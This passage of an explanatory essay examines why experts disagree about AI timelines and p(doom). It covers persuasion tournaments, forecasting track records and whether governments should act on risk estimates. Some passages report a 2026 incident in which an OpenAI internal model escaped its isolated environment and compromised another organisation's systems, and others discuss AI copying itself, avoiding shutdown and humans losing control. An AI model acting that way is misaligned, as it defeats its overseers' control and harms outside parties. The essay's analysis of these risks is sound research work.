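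Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems find ways to make much better use of a fixed supply of computer chips, and each improvement helps them find the next. Ten years' progress might then take six months. Erdil thinks there is not enough evidence to expect this soon, and gives a median date of 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will probably accelerate greatly afterwards.

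Erdil works for a leading AI company, so some people in the industry also doubt that an explosion is imminent. His estimate is also high by the standards of most public debate. Patel had expected an argument but found that they agreed on more than he had thought, including that a serious plan is needed in either case.

The difference between 20% and 50% is too small to explain the range of p(doom). If Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed about everything that would follow an intelligence explosion, their estimates of catastrophe from one would differ by a factor of only about two and a half. But they also disagreed about what would follow. Today's models mostly behave well towards people, and they disagreed about how much we can infer from this about future systems that greatly outnumber and outthink us. Kokotajlo expects that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years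 unless the companies slow down substantially, though he does not expect everyone to be dead by then.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims that people often accept or reject together: that AI research will soon be automated, that superintelligence will arrive rapidly, and that the world will change radically soon after. Someone might accept the first and doubt the third, because factories, laboratories and laws may change more slowly than software. Narayanan similarly argues that no achievement in a company's laboratory will suddenly leave everyone unemployed.

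### The 2022 persuasion tournament

If experts disagree because they have not heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where specialists and superforecasters worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments.

| Median estimate for 2100, in Rosenberg and colleagues | AI experts | Superforecasters |
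|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |

Neither group persuaded the other much. The experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for every extinction risk, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, but the gap was largest for AI. The two groups often agreed about how AI would develop over the next few years.

Critics suggested that the deadlock might not reflect a real disagreement. The superforecasters might not have had time to absorb an unfamiliar argument while answering a dozen other questions, and some of the "AI experts" might have known little about AI risk.

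### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group. Rosenberg and colleagues paired the eleven sceptics, who had all put extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, with eleven AI safety researchers and other specialists who were expected to put existential catastrophe above 10%. Over eight weeks the participants read, debated online and met for video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

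The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main cause of the disagreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each side for the other's best arguments, the answers mostly matched what the other side had written. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out one notable argument from the worried group, that survival requires many things to go right.

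The two sides also gave similar odds that by 2100 AI would exceed human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the worried group. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that many awkward tasks would still require people.

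Rosenberg and colleagues identify three other sources of the gap. The groups differed over how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

The difficulty of killing everyone was especially important because, under the study's definition, an existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that left the world with fewer than a million people or a tiny economy for at least a million years. A future in which AI ruled over a large and prosperous human population would not have counted, although many people would call that an existential catastrophe. When asked instead how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics gave a median of 1% and the worried group 32%. The gap was still very large, so the groups disagreed about more than whether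 a few people would survive in remote places.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within 1,000 years AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The longer period and the broader list of outcomes could each have narrowed the gap, and the study does not separate their effects.

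### Why views barely moved

The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view on the larger dispute. They concentrated on questions that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would be expected to reduce the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

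That is only about 5% of the disagreement, partly for a mathematical reason. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose a sceptic with a p(doom) of 1% gives some alarming discovery a 20% chance. They might move to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it did not:

(20% × 3.37%) + (80% × 0.41%) = 1%

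A sceptic who starts at 0.1% is even less likely to make a large upward revision. They cannot consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. In general, someone who is nearly sure there is no danger must also be nearly sure they won't see evidence that changes their mind much.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The sceptics would have learned most from the development of lethal technologies or real demonstrations of AI seeking power, and the worried group from progress in alignment research. Neither group would have learned much from AI's near-term effect on the economy, though commentators often treat it as a test of who is right.

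Some of the evidence that the sceptics asked for may now exist. Field recounts that in July 2026 one of OpenAI's internal models broke out of its isolated environment and compromised another organisation's systems. The model escaped without human direction, but the incident does not show that it could copy itself, support itself and resist shutdown. A sceptic could therefore be more worried than before and still consider the original question unanswered.

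The two groups' answers to specific questions rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so rapid extinction would be a remarkable exception. The worried group started from what happened to other species, such as large mammals, when more intelligent humans arrived. Both views draw on history, but they suggest very different odds of extinction. The worried group also placed more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps.

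Commenters on the institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this last difference. One suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to use theory because they have no precedent to cite. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade good forecasters is a bad sign. The second commenter's argument is a reasonable one, though superforecasters haven't been shown to forecast well over such long periods.

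Group loyalty may also matter. For both sides, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. That can be sensible, since a trusted colleague's change of mind may mean that new evidence has appeared. It can also stop a whole group from changing its view if everyone waits for everyone else. Rosenberg and colleagues think the explanation based on new evidence is more likely, but they did not test it.

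The study shows that intelligent people can understand each other and still disagree by a factor of more than 100. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who already disagreed strongly, so the study doesn't show that this is typical of experts. Experts with less settled opinions might have changed their views more.

### Agreement about precautions

Large differences in p(doom) do not always lead to different policies. One sceptic in the study said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity. Growiec and Prettner similarly find, using an economic model, that even a small probability of extinction justifies heavy spending on safety. Their result assumes a limit to how much extra wealth can improve people's lives. Without that limit, enormous growth could outweigh the risk, though the model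 still supports substantial spending to reduce it.

In November 2025 the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems on its own, that developers should accept more transparency and independent audits, and that governments should watch for secret recursive self-improvement. The *AI as Normal Technology* team can support that monitoring without thinking such self-improvement likely, and Narayanan now considers fully automatic self-improvement a better target for regulation than superintelligence itself.

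Experts disagree again when a precaution requires a major sacrifice. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better methods for the most advanced AI until security and alignment catch up. Erdil, who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at one in five, thinks it is too early to pause.

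## Why is the future of AI so hard to predict?

AI forecasters have few comparable past cases to learn from, and they rarely find out whether their long-range forecasts were right. In recent years, most groups of forecasters have underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow, especially in mathematics, though some forecasts of AI test scores a year ahead were close. But a forecaster's accuracy about what AI can do is only weak evidence that they are right about the risk of catastrophe, and people disagree about whether governments should use estimates of that risk at all.

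### No agreed class of past cases

Forecasters usually start from a reference class, a set of similar past events. To estimate a driver's risk of crashing, for example, they look at earlier crashes by similar drivers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction caused by AI has no such class. They think none of the events people have tried using, which include animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

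A forecast about AI can depend largely on which past events the forecaster compares it to. In the 2023 study, the sceptics started from slow historical change and the worried experts started from animal extinctions, and the two groups continued to disagree widely.

A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can work out how much rarer the large ones are. Physicists can also estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory exists for how companies, governments and future AI systems will behave.

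Experts are uncertain about their own forecasts, as well as disagreeing with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) attributes 51% of the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to individual experts' uncertainty about their own answers, so about half of the uncertainty would remain even if the experts settled their differences.

### Little feedback

People get better at prediction when they quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, compared AI forecasting with the conditions under which psychologists have found that experts perform well, such as repeated tasks and quick feedback. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive meets almost none of these conditions. A researcher who predicts that it will arrive in 2060 may not learn for decades whether the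 prediction was right.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", which is progress through steady work and money, from "insight", which requires a new idea. Project managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but nobody knows when a new idea will come. Armstrong and Sotala's example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. They took its age as a hint that a proof was probably not close. AGI may be even harder to predict, because nobody knows which new ideas it needs, or whether it needs any.

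### Shifting definitions

A precisely defined forecast is easier to check, but the definition may miss what people care about. On the forecasting website Metaculus, more than 1,300 people collectively gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The rules defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% estimate but thought such exam results do not help predict whether AI will replace workers.

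Asking a judge to decide also has a drawback, because the forecasts become partly predictions of the judge's opinion. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, where experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity, one question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. AI experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Similarly, some of LEAP's forecasts are predictions of how its panel will vote.

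### Research that speeds itself up

Extending a past trend works only while its causes stay much the same, and AI that does AI research would change the causes of AI progress. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. The median researcher thought there was about an even chance that this argument is broadly correct.

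Uncertainty about whether research will speed up makes a single predicted date misleading. Suppose AGI needs another 30 years of research at today's pace. If AI makes research ten times as fast after five years, the remaining 25 years of work take two and a half, and AGI arrives in seven and a half years. A forecaster who thinks this speedup is as likely as no change in pace has an average forecast of about 19 years, but AGI doesn't arrive close to then in either case.

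### Outcomes that depend on human choices

The dates of AI advances also depend on what companies decide to attempt. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven mathematical problems, known as the Millennium Prize problems. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had solved only one. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on the remaining six on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of them. A week later, OpenAI published a solution to one, after spending millions of dollars on computing. To predict that date, a forecaster would have had to foresee the rumours and the budget as well as the technology.

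AI Impacts reduces the effect of human choices on its forecasts by asking when a task will be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could make AI do it within a year if it chose to. Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to separate from human choices. If governments act on a warning and nothing terrible happens, it may be unclear whether the warning was wrong or the action prevented a catastrophe.

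A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out another difference between AI and asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such natural baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. One person may therefore estimate p(doom) by assuming that people carry on as they are, while another allows for everything people might do in response to the danger.

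### Famous errors in both directions

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". A newspaper report of his remarks helped prompt another physicist, Leo Szilard, to think of a nuclear chain reaction. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and ran the first self-sustaining reactor in 1942. Rutherford was right that the methods known in 1933 used more energy than they produced, but he wrongly assumed that nobody would find a very different one.

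In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. They still cannot. Early programs had proved theorems and played chess, and Simon presumably expected the remaining abilities to follow at a similar pace.

Famous wrong predictions are a biased sample, because people repeat them for being wrong. AI Impacts lists a 1970s survey in which 67 AI and computer science researchers were "not especially optimistic" about human-level AI. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a collection of public predictions, shows that people who announce a date in public choose earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. So Simon may have been more optimistic than most of his colleagues.

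For the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts more systematically, analysing more than 80,000 forecasts about politics and economics by 284 specialists. On average, the specialists did little better than chance and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that a trend would continue. Those who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. In later forecasting tournaments, Tetlock identified "superforecasters" who were reliably better than others, but mostly on questions whose answers were known within about a year.

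### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive, and found that gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. They also tested two popular jokes about forecasters. They found little support for the joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check were within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They found some support for the joke that AI is always about 20 years away, since about a third of the predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead.

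Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, came from a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they thought a spreadsheet column recorded whether people were experts, when it recorded how people reached their predictions. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again.

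| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though the numbers are small. People who believe AGI is near are more likely to work on it, so their optimism is not evidence that they know more.

Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. This is weaker evidence against the others than it seems, because only predictions whose dates had passed could have failed by 2012. And people who keep predicting human-level AI "in 15 to 25 years" will eventually be right. Someone who said this in 2012 was predicting it between 2027 and 2037, a range that includes the median date for AGI that the AI safety leaders gave in 2026.

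### Thirteen years earlier in one year

Respondents to AI Impacts surveys have changed their forecasts abruptly. In 2016, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. By 2022 that date had moved only one year, to 2060, but in 2023 it was 2047. The date for full automation of labour moved even further between 2022 and 2023, from 2164 to 2116.

Nobody can check these forecasts yet, because high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) does not exist. But the predicted date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so it is not a precise estimate.

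Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 specific tasks in both years. The forecasts moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of only one year earlier. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, 15 had later predicted dates in 2023. The 2023 respondents evidently thought the earlier researchers had been too hopeful about many small steps, even though they themselves expected the final goal sooner.

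### The Millennium Prize problems

Mathematics provides a clearer test. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof was 17 million lines long, written in a programming language that lets computers check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs and confirmed the proof the next day.

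In 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. OpenAI's solution in September 2026 met this condition, and so did the Riemann proof ten weeks later.

The typical expert was therefore right that it would probably happen but is unlikely to have expected it so soon. If a 60% chance over 15 years is spread so that each year carries the same risk of a solution, the chance in any one year is:

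1 − 0.40^(1/15) = about 6%

Most experts presumably thought early years less likely than late ones, so their estimate for 2026 would have been lower still.

The AI Impacts forecast was much further off. Its 2023 respondents estimated when AI could solve one of a list of famous unsolved problems, such as the Millennium problems, "without more input from humans". Their combined forecast reached 50% later than their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which reached 50% in 2047.

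The Riemann proof may not have met this stricter condition. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search himself and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid motion fits the condition better. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI attributes the proof to an internal AI system. The Pioneer reports that up to 10,000 AI agents worked on it at once, for about 88 hours in total.

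Human work may have contributed even to that result. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's software. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Even allowing for that, AI was far ahead of the AI Impacts forecast.

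People close to the work were surprised too. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Kai Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Their forecast may still have been reasonable, since one in ten events with a 10% chance should happen.

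Mathematicians are also still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, the Riemann hypothesis was closer to a solution than most people thought, and part of the forecasting error came from misjudging the mathematics rather than AI.

### Scoring the persuasion tournament

By 2025, researchers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results that happened.

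| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

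AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated how fast AI would progress, superforecasters by more. The results on green technology suggest caution about trusting AI experts more, because specialists in that field were further off than superforecasters, though both were too optimistic. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Specialists in both fields expected faster progress than superforecasters did. AI experts may have done better partly because people tend to be hopeful about their own field, and this time the field advanced quickly.

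Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat a rule that assumes no change or one that extends the current trend, much as Tetlock had found with earlier experts. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, which is a good reason to prefer it to the opinion of one prominent person.

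### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Some shorter-term forecasts were much more accurate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's predictions for 2025 from a survey by the website AI Digest. The respondents were unusually worried and expected rapid progress. Half thought HLMI would arrive by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

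| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
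| Americans calling computers or technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, though some forecasters had an advantage because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. The forecasts were less accurate for Cybench and least accurate for events outside the laboratory. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. They also overestimated how much AI would worry the public.

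Even people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within a few years could underestimate how fast AI companies would grow. Those who expected it by 2030 were no more accurate overall than those who expected it later. Someone can also predict AI systems' test scores for the next year well and still be wrong about how much those scores matter.

In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median expert forecast was that AI would be able to complete software tasks of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The median was 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already more than the public's forecast and only 18 minutes short of the experts'. With more than seven months left in the year, all three forecasts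 were probably too low.

Forecasters did best when they had a recent series of scores to extend and a deadline about a year away. They did worst on sudden achievements in mathematics and on accelerating growth, the conditions that matter most for forecasting AGI.

### Why good capability forecasts do not validate p(doom)

AI has mostly advanced faster than forecasters expected, but that doesn't show that the people who were most worried were right, because powerful AI is only one of the steps that lead to catastrophe. A forecaster who correctly predicts that AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis shows some understanding of how quickly AI is becoming capable, but not of whether it will be misaligned or whether people could stop it.

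Evidence about capabilities should still change some estimates. The invented sceptic in the earlier four-step example gave powerful AI a 60% chance and had a p(doom) of 0.24%. If the news from mathematics raised that 60% to 90%, the sceptic's p(doom) would rise to 0.36%, still far below the worried person's 16%.

Experts disagree even about what the Riemann proof implies for AI's capabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic AI safety researchers, compared it to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium. Kai Williams thinks the proof could be a sign that superintelligence is close. But he also thinks the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so AI could solve the hardest of them and still struggle to plan a wedding.

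The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how well tournament participants did on the first 38 questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Only a few of those questions concerned AI, so a link could still appear when more answers are known in 2030.

Waiting will not settle the matter quickly either. Suppose that at the end of 2026 one forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2100, and another gives 0.5%. Each spreads the risk evenly over the 74 years, so that every year is equally dangerous. The probability that each assigns to ten years without a catastrophe is:

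- first forecaster: 0.90^(10/74) = 98.59%
- second forecaster: 0.995^(10/74) = 99.93%

Ten years without a catastrophe are only about 1.014 times as likely on the second forecaster's view as on the first's (99.93% versus 98.59%). An observer who initially thought the two equally likely to be right would end the decade 50.3% confident in the second. The first could still reasonably give an 8.7% chance of catastrophe before 2101. Even reaching 2101 without a catastrophe would be only about 1.11 times as likely on the second view as on the first.

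Extreme predictions with early dates are easier to test by waiting. Suppose one forecaster gave a 90% chance of catastrophe within ten years and another gave almost none. If the ten years passed without a catastrophe, an observer should strongly favour the second forecaster, who had considered that outcome about ten times as likely as the first had. Most p(doom) estimates are lower and have later dates. A correct prediction of extinction could also never be confirmed, because nobody would survive to check it.

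### Should governments use these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They object to governments using these estimates to impose burdens on people, for example by restricting the release of AI models, when nobody can justify the numbers to those affected. They do not object to researchers estimating existential risk as an academic exercise, and they accept forecasts of milestones that people can check, such as test scores or economic effects.

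Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of extinction risk unjustified, partly because forecasters have no reference class or reliable theory and must rely on intuition. In the persuasion tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to work on it, and those who fear it are more likely to take up forecasting.

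Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions does not help much, because it can't show whether the forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They calculate that if two forecasters both knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a figure below 1%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably, under a common scoring rule, that the other was better.

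That calculation mixes rare events with ordinary ones, which hides the difference. A researcher who examined only the rare events would need far fewer events to detect it. If their true probabilities averaged 0.5%, about 10 out of 2,000 would happen, whereas the cautious forecaster would expect 20. The harder problem is that nobody has 2,000 events that resemble extinction caused by AI.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people cannot avoid estimating the risk, because they do so whenever they call it "negligible" or "urgent". Readers understand such words very differently, and a number at least makes the claim clear. Hickman worked for Metaculus, which publishes forecasts, and so had an interest in defending them.

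Hickman's main example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In the winter of 2021–22, Foreign Policy and Al Jazeera published articles arguing that Russia would not, or probably would not, invade, while President Joe Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". Metaculus users gave an invasion a 34% chance in mid-December and 45% in late January. Their estimate rose to 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that a changing probability can be useful even when an event has few close precedents. But those forecasters could watch troops gather near a border and learned the answer within weeks, so the example supports forecasting AI milestones better than it supports forecasting extinction.

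Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Hickman imagines a person who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a huge AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated estimate. Nobody could have noticed the inconsistency if the person had only called the risk "tiny".

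The strongest reason to want some estimate is that governments have to decide what to do, and doing nothing is also a decision. If they weigh costs against benefits, a precaution is worthwhile when:

probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × loss from catastrophe > cost of the precaution

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000,000 units. Safety tests that cost 100 units and reduce the risk by a tenth are worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%. A long halt to AI development that costs 20,000 units and halves the risk is worthwhile only above 4%. The forecasters at 10% and 0.5% should therefore both support the tests but disagree about the halt. A government doesn't need a precise p(doom) to decide on cheap precautions, but for expensive ones it has to judge, at least roughly, whether the risk is above the threshold.

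The method fails if the loss has no limit. Some people count all the future generations who would never live, which makes the loss so large that almost any probability justifies almost any precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God even if the chance that he exists is tiny.

They recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also believe that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader added that a careful government should also ask whether its policies would be good enough if the risk turned out to be high.
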